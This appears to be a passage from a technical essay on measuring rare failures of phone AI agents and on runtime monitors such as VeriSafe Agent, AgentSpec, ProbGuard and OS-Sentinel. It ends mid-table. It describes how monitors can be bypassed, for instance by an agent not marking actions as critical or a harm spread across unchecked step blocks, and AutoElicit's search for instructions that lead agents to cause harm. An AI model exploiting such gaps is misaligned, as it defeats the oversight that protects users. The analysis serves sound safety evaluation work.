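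The runs must also be independent, and tests of agents often are not. The 250 tasks in MobileSafetyBench come from 110 scenarios. If an agent always behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, a result with no failures would count as only 110 tests, and the bound would be 2.7% instead of 1.2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems in AI companies' published results. One OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither number can simply be used as n. A reported "0%" may not mean zero failures if the report omits the number of tests and how it rounded.

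Human supervision also makes an agent's record harder to interpret. If users stopped the agent's worst payments before they went through, a clean payment record partly reflects the users' vigilance and is weaker evidence of how the agent would act alone.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors. A detector with recall r catches all of m unsafe cases with probability r^m, so the lowest recall compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/m). The smallest risk category that Sun and colleagues use has only four runs. A perfect score on four cases is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, so it could come from a detector that misses half of such cases. To show a recall of at least 95%, a detector must catch all of 59 unsafe cases, and to show 99% it must catch all of 299.

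### Tests that do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the agent. Write w_k for the share of real tasks that are of kind k, and p_k for the agent's failure rate on them. The rate that users experience is

p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …

The writers of a benchmark choose the share of each kind of task when they write it by hand. The Phone-Harm benchmark by Feng and colleagues, for example, is split evenly between harmful and harmless tasks. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of risky tasks and 0.01% of routine ones. It would fail about 5% of the time on an evenly split benchmark, but 0.11% of the time in real use if only one real task in a hundred were risky.

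The failure rate in use can also be higher than 3/n, because that bound applies only to the risky tasks that the test writers thought of. An agent may pass all of those and then fail on a task that nobody considered risky, like the change of difficulty level in the language-learning app.

Attacks make the shares even harder to estimate. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, treats the fraction of hostile users as an adjustable number, η. For a phone agent, η could be the share of tasks that contain a hostile message. If the agent fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary tasks and 5% of attacked ones, its overall failure rate is 1.5 in 100,000 when η is 0.01% and 51 in 100,000 when η is 1%, even though the agent itself has not changed.

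Sampling tests from logged requests or a trial with real users brings the proportions in the test set closer to those in real use. But a phone request makes sense only alongside that user's contacts, messages and calendar, so realistic samples contain private data. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, including that test results carry over to other conditions.

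### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

More often, testers do find failures, and want to know what they have missed. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks sampled from real requests and goes wrong in 20 of them:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrote to the wrong contact | 9 |
| Shared more than the user wanted | 5 |
| Ordered an item twice | 2 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure as f_1/n, where f_1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. Here that is 4/500, or 0.8%. The estimate treats a run picked at random from the 500 as if it were the next one. That run shows a new kind of failure only if no other run showed the same kind, which is true of four of the 500.

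The remaining 99.2% is one measure of coverage, the estimated share of future runs that will bring no new kind of failure. Coverage is much lower when measured as the share of kinds already found. The Chao1 estimator gives the number of unseen kinds as about f_1²/(2f_2), where f_2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. That gives 16/2 = 8, so the testers have found only 7 of about 15 kinds, or 47%. The missing kinds are rare, but one of them could be emptying a bank account. Because the counts are so small, the estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If one more kind had appeared twice, the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall from eight to four.

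*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimators to software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to work out how many species a survey has missed. It treats each test input as an animal and the path the input takes through the program as its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of varied inputs, on an image-handling library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the estimated share of paths found had risen from 78% to 98%. The library never crashed, but because a crash would have counted as a new path, the chance of a new path was also an upper limit on the chance of a crash.

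That last step is hard to repeat with phone agents. If testers record only failures and see none, f_1 is zero and the estimator gives 0%, which is less useful than the rule of three. Böhme avoids this by counting every path, but an agent that sends the door code to the wrong Alex may follow a path testers have seen many times. His results also apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents and to developers who check results as they come in. An ordinary 95% bound is not valid if the developer stops as soon as the number looks low enough, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run of results. The paper's bound remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

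It works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least u. The bettor starts with 1 and after each run multiplies the total by

1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the run showed a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the claim is false. With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 runs in a row without a new kind of failure, almost the same as the rule of three. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that failures found early do not count against the agent for ever.

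On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than Good-Turing, even without the correction that repeated checking requires. The developer decides what counts as a new failure, for example one that no existing fix would have prevented. As with SafeAudit's patterns, sorting failures into broader categories makes the same tests look more complete.

### Spending more tests on risky situations

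Many tests in a random sample of phone use would probably involve browsing. A developer can instead use stratified sampling: divide tasks into groups, test the risky groups more heavily, and combine the results by weighting each group's failure rate by its share w_k of real phone use.

Concentrating tests on risky tasks can leave more uncertainty about the overall failure rate than testing tasks at random. Suppose 5% of real tasks involve paying, sending or deleting, and the developer spends 900 of 1,000 tests on them. If all the tests are clean, these risky tasks add at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the other 100 tests are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% on routine tasks, which make up 95% of use. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 2.8%, whereas 1,000 clean random tests would have put it below 0.3%. Concentrating on risky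 tasks makes sense if the developer has other reasons to believe that routine ones are safe, or mainly cares about harms that only risky tasks can cause.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual situations. The tester chooses situations with probabilities Q that favour failures, instead of their real probabilities P, and corrects for this afterwards:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(z_i) × P(z_i)/Q(z_i),

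where f(z_i) is 1 if the agent fails in situation z_i and 0 otherwise. Suppose one real inbox in 1,000 holds two payment links, and the tester puts two links in half of 1,000 test inboxes. The agent pays through the wrong link in 50 of them and makes no other mistakes. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A random sample of the same size would have included about one such inbox.

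In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models fail on school maths problems. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take 10 million random tests. But failures cluster. In one type of problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's errors occurred when the fraction 2/7 appeared. Kim and colleagues therefore start with random problems and repeatedly shift the sampling towards values that appear in the failures. This needed up to 156 times fewer model calls than random testing. Someone testing a mobile agent could do the same with the number of payment links, but only if they had thought to vary it.

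*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that failures that Q makes too unlikely receive extremely large weights and can ruin the estimate. In the inbox example, one failure among the 500 ordinary inboxes would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 480.

The model's own randomness is another source of rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same 313 harmful questions many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in one attempt, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues also estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighting the answers with the formula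 above. Small changes in wording greatly affected the rates. One of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

To use this on a phone agent, a tester would need access to the model's weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The ratios P/Q also multiply over a run. If the altered model were twice as likely to take each of 12 harmful steps, the product for the run would be 1/4,096, and small differences per step would make this product vary enormously between runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered model. It regularly moves the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem likely to turn harmful. Testers could try this with half-finished phone runs,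 since an emulator can save and copy its state.

### Searching for failures

If the aim is to find failures rather than to measure how common they are, the tester can drop the weights and use each result to choose the next test. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a system called AutoElicit that does this for agents on desktop computers:

1. A language model reads a harmless task and proposes a harm that the agent might cause by accident, along with a small change to the instruction that makes it more likely.
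2. Other models check that the new instruction is realistic and does not ask for the harm.
3. The agent carries out the instruction, and a judge model looks for harm in the record.
4. If there is none, the first model uses the record to revise the instruction, for up to ten rounds.

In one case, a user wanted a restricted account for remote login, and the agent turned on password login for the whole computer, which made it easier to attack.

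With GPT-5 revising the instructions, the search got Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to cause harm in 72.5% of the proposed cases involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several apps. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, tested on a smaller sample, the rate was at least 85% in both groups. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a selection of the reported harms, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

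Some of these harms might have occurred without any change to the instructions. Jones, Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks that Haiku had completed five times without harm, but five clean runs are compatible with a harm rate of 45% per run. Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation, though. The filter seems to have removed 8 of the 66 tasks, which would fit a harm rate of about 2.5% per run if every task had the same rate. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would cause harm only about 23% of the time.

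The 72.5% is the search's success rate and doesn't estimate how often users' requests end in harm. Testers can't convert one into the other because they don't know how likely a user is to write each instruction (P) or how likely the search was to produce it (Q). A search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones if it doesn't test the instructions that cause them. If a search finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply because the tests were not a random sample.

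The search does provide a list of things to fix. For example, agents deleted too much when given vague requests to clean up, which phone users also make. The failures were not limited to one model. When Jones, Zhang and colleagues gave 117 of the confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

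Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, searched simulated workplaces for ways a robot could injure a worker. An exhaustive search became infeasible as the simulations became more detailed. A two-stage method performed better overall. It searched a simplified model exhaustively, then replayed the dangerous sequences in the detailed simulation. For a phone, the simplified model could be a map of an app's screens, and the detailed one could be an emulator.

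### Forecasting from a small test

Another approach is to extrapolate from a modest number of tests to the scale of real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces a harmful answer. Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so they study how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. If p is that probability, −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 1.5:

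| Queries | −ln p | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. Jones, Tong and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so its forecasts would not account for a fraudster who keeps changing a message until it works.

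None of these studies of rare failures tested agents on phones. AutoElicit ran on desktop computers, and the others used text questions, maths problems or coding sessions. For most of their forecasts, Jones, Tong and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without generating it. Testers cannot calculate the probability that a phone agent's tap will cause harm this way, because the tap's effect depends on how the apps respond. Running 1,000 situations 100 times each would take 69 days at a minute per run, and the tester would have to restore the same inbox, contacts and calendar before every repeat.

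## Checking actions against rules and formal specifications

A developer can turn each user request into a set of conditions and have a monitor check the agent's actions against them, without listing everything that can go wrong. For example, if the user asks for a table at restaurant R before 7 pm, a booking at restaurant S or for 7.30 pm violates the conditions, whatever caused the mistake.

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for Android phones, called VeriSafe Agent. It sits between the agent and the apps and checks actions before they run, because a payment cannot be undone. The usual alternative is to use a second language model to review every step. That model has to predict what each tap will do, which can be as hard as choosing the tap, and its errors add up over a long task.

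### From an instruction to a specification

VeriSafe Agent uses a language model once, to translate the instruction into logical rules. In the paper's main example, the user wants a table at restaurant R for some time before 7 pm, and wants the agent to leave things alone if there is none. The translation has three rules:

1. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true) → Reserve
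2. Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = true) → Done
3. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true) → Done

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow points from the conditions to the step they allow. Logicians call a rule of this form a Horn clause. RestaurantInfo and ReserveInfo are state predicates, statements about the app that are true or false at any moment. Each contains constraints that compare a variable with a fixed value. A constraint counts as false until the app has supplied a value for its variable, so a booking with no time chosen cannot pass.

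The model that writes the rules (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the instruction and a list of the app's predicates. A program checks the rules' grammar and the types of their values. For example, it would reject a rule in which a restaurant name is "greater than 100". A second model then translates the rules back into English, and a third compares the result with the original instruction. If either check finds a problem, the first model tries again.

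### How the monitor reads the app

The monitor gets its facts from the app's own code. The app's developer uses a library from Lee, Lee and colleagues to define the predicates and attach a trigger to each button that matters. When the agent taps "Search", the trigger first reports what is about to change, for example that the restaurant's name will be "R". The button's normal code runs only if the check allows it. Some facts, such as whether the restaurant's server accepted the booking, are known only after the action, so the app reports them then.

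Here is how the check would handle an agent that picks the wrong time. The times are invented, but the responses follow the paper's design.

| Agent's action | What the app reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for R | name = "R" | Allowed |
| Selects 19:30 | time = 19:30 | Held back, with a warning that the time should be before 19:00 |
| Selects 19:30 again | time = 19:30 | Allowed, but the condition is still false |
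| Taps "Reserve" | Nothing new | Blocked, with a list of the unmet conditions |
| Selects 18:30 | time = 18:30, available = true | Allowed |
| Taps "Reserve" | Nothing new | Allowed |

The first warning is only advice because a false condition can be a normal stage of a task. Someone buying three apples may have to add them to the basket one at a time, so the condition "three apples" is false after the first two taps. The block on "Reserve" is final, and the agent cannot get past it by repeating the action.

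The weak point is that the monitor relies on the agent to identify which actions, such as tapping "Reserve", need the stricter check. The agent's prompt asks it to mark an action as critical if the action is meant to achieve one of the objectives in the rules. An agent that taps "Reserve" while trying to open the menu would not mark the tap, and would get at most a warning that it could override. Developers could probably fix this by marking the button itself as critical, since the library already attaches code to buttons.

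### Results on 300 instructions

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the check on 300 instructions covering 18 apps. Half were paired with a sequence of taps that carried out the instruction correctly. They made the other half by changing a detail in the instruction, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so that the taps no longer matched. A perfect checker would pass the first half and flag the second.

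VeriSafe Agent was right about 94.3% of the instructions, or 98.3% when it could reuse predicates from earlier successful translations. With reuse, it raised four false alarms and missed one error. The higher figure depends on suitable predicates already being stored for the instruction, so 94.3% is the better guide to its accuracy on a new request.

The VeriSafe Agent paper reports a relative improvement in accuracy of 20.4% to 25.6% over having GPT-4o review each action, which implies that the GPT-4o reviewer was right about 78% of the time. On the simpler tasks, which averaged under six steps, a reviewer that saw the screen after each action did about as well as VeriSafe Agent, but it would have been too late to stop a payment. On the 25 hardest tasks, which averaged 19 steps, a reviewer that judged actions before they were taken wrongly flagged 60% of the correct runs.

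The researchers created every error in this test by editing the instruction, so each error contradicts something the user said. The test leaves out side effects that a user wouldn't think to mention, and an error such as confusing two lists of books is harmless. The result of one miss in 150 therefore shows how well the check detects departures from an instruction, which is only part of detecting harm. The researchers also had no access to the apps' source code, so they manually added the predicates the test needed, whereas a real app developer would have to guess which requests people will make.

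The check also helped the agent complete more tasks. On its own, the agent completed 10 of the 25 hardest tasks. With VeriSafe Agent's feedback it completed 19, or 23 with the stored predicates, while feedback from the reviewing models fixed none of the 15 failures. Some of this gain may not come from catching errors, because VeriSafe Agent's feedback also lists which conditions the agent has met and which remain. In one task, the unaided agent kept switching an upvote on and off because it did not track whether it had already voted. A simple progress list might have prevented this, and the experiment does not separate the effect of tracking progress from that of catching errors.

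### Conditions that nobody wrote

The check depends on app developers writing about 5 to 10 lines of code for each piece of state. Lee, Lee and colleagues also estimate 10 lines per app, which seems low for an app that lets people search, pay and send messages. They warn that very detailed predicates cause false alarms and that coarse ones leave loopholes.

Small choices in this code affect what gets recorded. In the paper's sample, the search button's trigger copies the text from the search field, so it records which restaurant the agent searched for. The developer would need another trigger to record which result the agent then opened. Someone also has to maintain the triggers whenever the app changes.

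Many developers have little reason to do this work. A shop that profits from add-ons gains nothing by reporting that the basket holds an item the user did not request. Some developers will probably refuse automation altogether, which ByteDance's proposed protocol would allow. Other checks need information from more than one app. For example, catching an agent that pays the rent through the wrong one of two links requires information about which email the link came from. The mail app has that information, but the payment page may not.

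A wrong translation can add a false condition, and the agent can then get stuck because it cannot override a block. It can also leave out a condition, so that the wrong action passes unnoticed. The restaurant example seems to have a condition missing. If the agent tries 6 pm and finds it taken, the third rule is satisfied and the task counts as complete, although 5.30 may be free. Repeating the whole check and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on 50 hard instructions to 96%, or 100% with stored predicates. Voting removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

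The system also compares text less strictly than the logic suggests. It converts two pieces of text to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and accepts them as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. This is sensible for dates, since "Jan 01" should match "January 1st", but risky for names, since two similar surnames might pass as the same person. Even an exact comparison would not distinguish two contacts who are both called Alex.

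Even a perfect translation of a user's request into formal rules contains only what the user said. For the user who asked an agent to share the day's schedule with a group, the natural conditions are that the events are today's and that the recipient is the group. An agent that shares the clinic visit meets both conditions, though the user would have excluded the visit if asked. The restaurant rules have the same gap, since they would allow a table at 11 in the morning.

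The rules also restrict only the steps they name. If the agent gives the restaurant app access to the user's contacts along the way, no rule has that step as its objective, so it goes unchecked. A stricter design would refuse every consequential action that the request does not mention, but it would also stop the agent from sharing a location that the app needs to find the restaurant.

For the same reason, a malicious request passes if the agent carries it out faithfully. If a user asks an agent to send threats to a former partner, the conditions require the right recipient and text. They only test whether the agent's actions match the request, unlike MobileSafetyBench's rules, which check for a particular harm in each task.

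The check works better against injection. The translation uses the user's words and the developer's predicates, so hostile text that the agent reads later cannot change the conditions. If the user named a delivery address, the check can block an order to any other address. But most people leave the address out because the app already has it, and then the check has nothing to compare the order's address with. A hijacked agent might also stop marking its actions as critical.

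### Rules that apply to every request

A rule that stays in force whatever the user asks can cover some of these gaps. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the agent must ask the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other possible responses are to stop, to take a set action or to have the model reconsider.

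AgentSpec's rules apply mainly to the agent's planned actions, while OS-Sentinel's Formal Verifier applies fixed rules to the system state trace. AgentSpec can therefore stop a transfer before it happens, even if the user never mentioned a limit on transfers. Its rules would also catch some malicious requests. A rule such as "Ask before sending medical information to a group" is easy to write, but somebody still has to supply the function that checks its condition. That function has to recognise medical information even in a calendar entry that gives only a hospital's name and a room.

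Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or drive a simulated car, but not on phones. For code, they report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions. Their detailed results show that the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the researchers had asked for. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They had also written the 25 rules from descriptions of the test's 25 kinds of risk, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would catch kinds of risk that nobody had described.

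In the household tests, the rules eliminated the dangerous actions in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous tasks. With this rule, nobody has to list the laptops, sockets and other things water can ruin. A phone could have a similar rule that allows payments only to saved payees. This would cover every unsaved payee, but the phone would have to ask the user each time they paid someone new.

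Writing the rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them, using a tenth of the cases as examples. For code, these rules caught 87% of the remaining risky cases. Some of the misses came from rules that protected the files named in the examples but not similar files in the same folder. In the household tests, a vague requirement about pouring led the model to ban all pouring. The paper reports 71% recall for the household rules, but elsewhere reports that they stopped 95.6% of risky cases. These figures should match, since recall is the share of risky cases caught.

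### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

A fixed rule can also come into force too late. A rule against collisions is of little use once the car can no longer brake in time. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to give earlier warnings by learning how an agent usually behaves. Their method is a form of probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state:

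1. An expert defines the unsafe state and chooses the yes-or-no facts needed to describe a situation. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.
2. The agent attempts tasks, and a program records each run as a sequence of states, where a state is one combination of the facts.
3. The program counts how often each state follows each other state, and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
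4. During use, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from there. If that chance is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose testers record a phone agent opening a private file 100 times. In 90 runs it closes the file, and in 10 it opens the sharing screen. From the sharing screen, it makes the file public 4 times and goes back 6 times. When the file opens, the estimated chance of staying safe is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%, but on the sharing screen it is 60%. With the threshold θ set to 70%, the monitor would step in on the sharing screen, before the file becomes public.

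These numbers come entirely from the recorded runs. If a possible step never occurred in them, simple counting gives it a probability of zero. To avoid this, the method adds one imaginary observation to every step that the expert considers possible:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_ij is the number of times state j followed state i, n_i is the number of observed steps from state i, and k_i is the number of possible next states. After 30 steps from a state with three possible successors, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. It gets the same 3% whether its true probability is one in a million or 9%, and 30 observations cannot tell these apart. A state that never appeared in the recordings is not in the model at all, so the monitor has no estimate for it.

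The choice of facts also limits coverage, as the choice of groups does when testers merge screens. If no fact records who can see a folder, the monitor cannot distinguish a private folder from a shared one, and more recordings would not help. Each added fact can double the number of states. Five facts give up to 32 states, the largest number for which the *ProbGuard* paper reports running times. Twenty facts could give over a million.

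In the household tests, the monitor's strictness had a large effect:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent was a better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

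In the driving tests, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation, and the shortest of these is too short to be useful. The earliest warning, 38.7 seconds ahead, came at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

*ProbGuard* presents its method as an improvement on AgentSpec because it looks ahead and needs no hand-written rules. Looking ahead does help, especially with harms that build up over several steps. Doing without hand-written rules is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because an expert still has to define the unsafe states and the facts, which took about 200 lines of code for the household robot. A fixed rule also needs no recordings and works the first time its condition occurs. A rule that requires confirmation before a file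 becomes public would cover the sharing example completely, as long as the user reads the question.

Recording enough runs is the greater obstacle on a phone. *ProbGuard* used 30 runs for each household task, but it calculates that a formal guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, or up to 69 days at a minute per run. The guarantee would put the estimated chance of staying safe within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, and only if the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next. That margin is far too wide for failures that occur once in a thousand runs. The counts from recorded runs also describe only one agent using one version of each app, so a new model or a redesigned sharing screen could make them wrong.

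## Combining system-level checks with a model's judgement

Hand-written rules cover only what somebody thought to write, and a model that reads the screen misses changes that don't appear there. OS-Sentinel, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the ACL conference in 2026, runs both kinds of check and combines their results. Its Formal Verifier applies the same rules to every app and task, so OS-Sentinel, unlike VeriSafe Agent, needs no code from app developers. Its Contextual Judge, a vision-language model, looks for harms that such rules cannot express.

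### The Formal Verifier

The verifier applies three checks at every step:

1. **Changed files.** A program compares the system state trace's hash of system files before and after the step, and flags the step if the two differ.
2. **Keywords.** The program searches the text on the screen for exact matches with a list of financial terms, personal identifiers and security credentials, such as "passport" or "recovery phrase". Each match adds to a risk score.
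3. **Patterns.** The program looks for text with the form of an email address, password, phone number or card number. These matches add more to the score than keywords do.

A step also counts as unsafe if its score passes a preset threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a keyword adds 1, a pattern adds 3 and the threshold is 5. A contacts page showing two email addresses, each matching a pattern, would score 6 and trigger an alarm, whatever the agent was doing there.

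The file check can find changes that no screenshot shows. Sun and colleagues give the example of an unauthorised edit to a settings file. But the hash doesn't show what changed or whether the user wanted the change.

The other two checks read the screen, although the verifier's stated purpose is to detect violations at the system level. Patterns account for 45% of the verifier's triggers, keywords for 36% and changed files for 19%, so about four fifths of the triggers come from text that the model could also have read. The system state trace also records network activity and permission changes, but none of the three checks uses these directly. An agent that uploads a private photo without altering a system file or displaying sensitive text would therefore not trigger the verifier.

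### The Contextual Judge

The judge model can read a run in three ways. In step-level detection, it assesses one action at a time. In consecutive mode, it reads non-overlapping blocks of five steps, and the whole run counts as unsafe if the model flags any block. In sampled mode, it reads five steps spread evenly over the run.

How the steps are divided affects which harms the judge can detect. For example, the agent shares a folder with a builder at step 3 and saves a passport scan there at step 12. In consecutive mode these steps fall into different blocks, so the judge never receives them together. In sampled mode, if the run has 12 steps, the judge receives steps 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, which include both. With just one more step in the run, it receives steps 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, which include neither.

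False alarms add up over blocks as they do over single actions. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of flagging each safe block, it would flag 19% of safe 7-step runs (two blocks) and 65% of safe 46-step runs (ten blocks).

Sun and colleagues describe the step-level judge as a guard that can intervene in real time, and their formula gives it only the current screen and action. However, the prompt they print also includes the next screen, so a judge using it can flag an action only after it has taken effect. The file check has the same limitation because it compares the phone before and after a step. Both could still stop a later step, such as sending a file that the agent has already attached.

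The paper is also inconsistent about whether the judge receives the user's initial instruction. The main text says that detectors receive it, but an appendix says that they never do, and the printed prompts contain only screens and actions. Without the instruction, a judge cannot determine whether the user requested, for example, a 500-dollar transfer. The prompts also omit one of the benchmark's ten risk categories, malicious use, which accounts for ten of the 102 unsafe runs.

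### What happens when either detector can raise the alarm

OS-Sentinel normally uses strict mode, in which a run counts as unsafe if either part flags it. The alternative is consensus mode, in which both parts must flag it.

Suppose one detector has a recall of 0.6 and another 0.5, both wrongly flag 0.2 of safe runs, and their errors are independent. Strict mode misses an unsafe run only if both detectors miss it, so its recall is

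1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

It passes a safe run only if both detectors pass it, so its false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.2) = 0.36.

In consensus mode, the recall is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all runs judged correctly, and F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

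where TP is the number of unsafe runs flagged, FP the number of safe runs flagged and FN the number of unsafe runs missed. If half of the runs are unsafe, the example gives these scores:

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 60% | 20% | 70% | 66.7 |
| Second alone | 50% | 20% | 65% | 58.8 |
| Strict mode | 80% | 36% | 72% | 74.1 |
| Consensus mode | 30% | 4% | 63% | 44.8 |

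Accuracy hardly improves in strict mode, because the additional false alarms nearly offset the additional unsafe runs it detects. F1 rises more, because it doesn't count safe runs correctly identified as safe.

Real detectors are rarely independent. If these two missed completely different unsafe runs but raised false alarms on the same safe ones, strict mode would catch every unsafe run with a false-alarm rate of only 20%. If they missed the same unsafe runs but raised false alarms on completely different safe ones, recall would stay at 60% while the false-alarm rate rose to 40%. How well a combination works therefore depends on how the detectors' errors overlap, which can't be determined from their separate scores.

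### Results with six judge models

Sun and colleagues tested OS-Sentinel on their 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, with six judge models from 2024 and 2025. In consecutive mode, the scores were:

| Judge model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined | F1 alone | F1 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.4% | 58.3% | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.4% | 57.4% | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.8% | 61.8% | 36.8 | 63.9 |
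| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 60.8% | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 61.3% | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 71.7% | 57.1 | 73.0 |

A rule-only baseline had an accuracy of 54.5% and an F1 of 52.7. It is a weak comparison because its rules come from MobileSafetyBench, where each rule checks for the harm in a particular task.

The paper claims improvements of 10% to 30%. This fits the F1 gains in the table, which range from 9 to 27 points. The accuracy gains are much smaller, except with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and accuracy does not improve with GPT-4o.

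A detector that flags everything puts these scores in perspective. On a set that is half unsafe, it has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of

2 × 102 / (2 × 102 + 102 + 0) = 66.7.

With the first five judges, the combined system beats a constant alarm's F1 in only two of ten results (five per mode), scoring 66.9 and 67.0. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly ahead, at 73.0 in consecutive mode and 70.2 in sampled mode. The combined systems are still better than a constant alarm, because their accuracy is above 50% in every case. F1 is a poor measure of this because a detector can raise its F1 on this set by flagging more runs at random. Flagging a random half gives an F1 of about 50, and flagging a random three quarters gives about 60.

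### Extra catches and extra false alarms

The published scores contain enough information to recover the error rates. If half of the runs are unsafe, A is the accuracy and F is the F1 as a fraction, then

recall = F(1 − A) / (1 − F), and
false-alarm rate = recall + 1 − 2A.

Multiplying each rate by 102 gives the number of runs:

| Judge model | Unsafe runs caught, alone | Unsafe runs caught, combined | Safe runs flagged, alone | Safe runs flagged, combined |
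|---|---|---|---|---|
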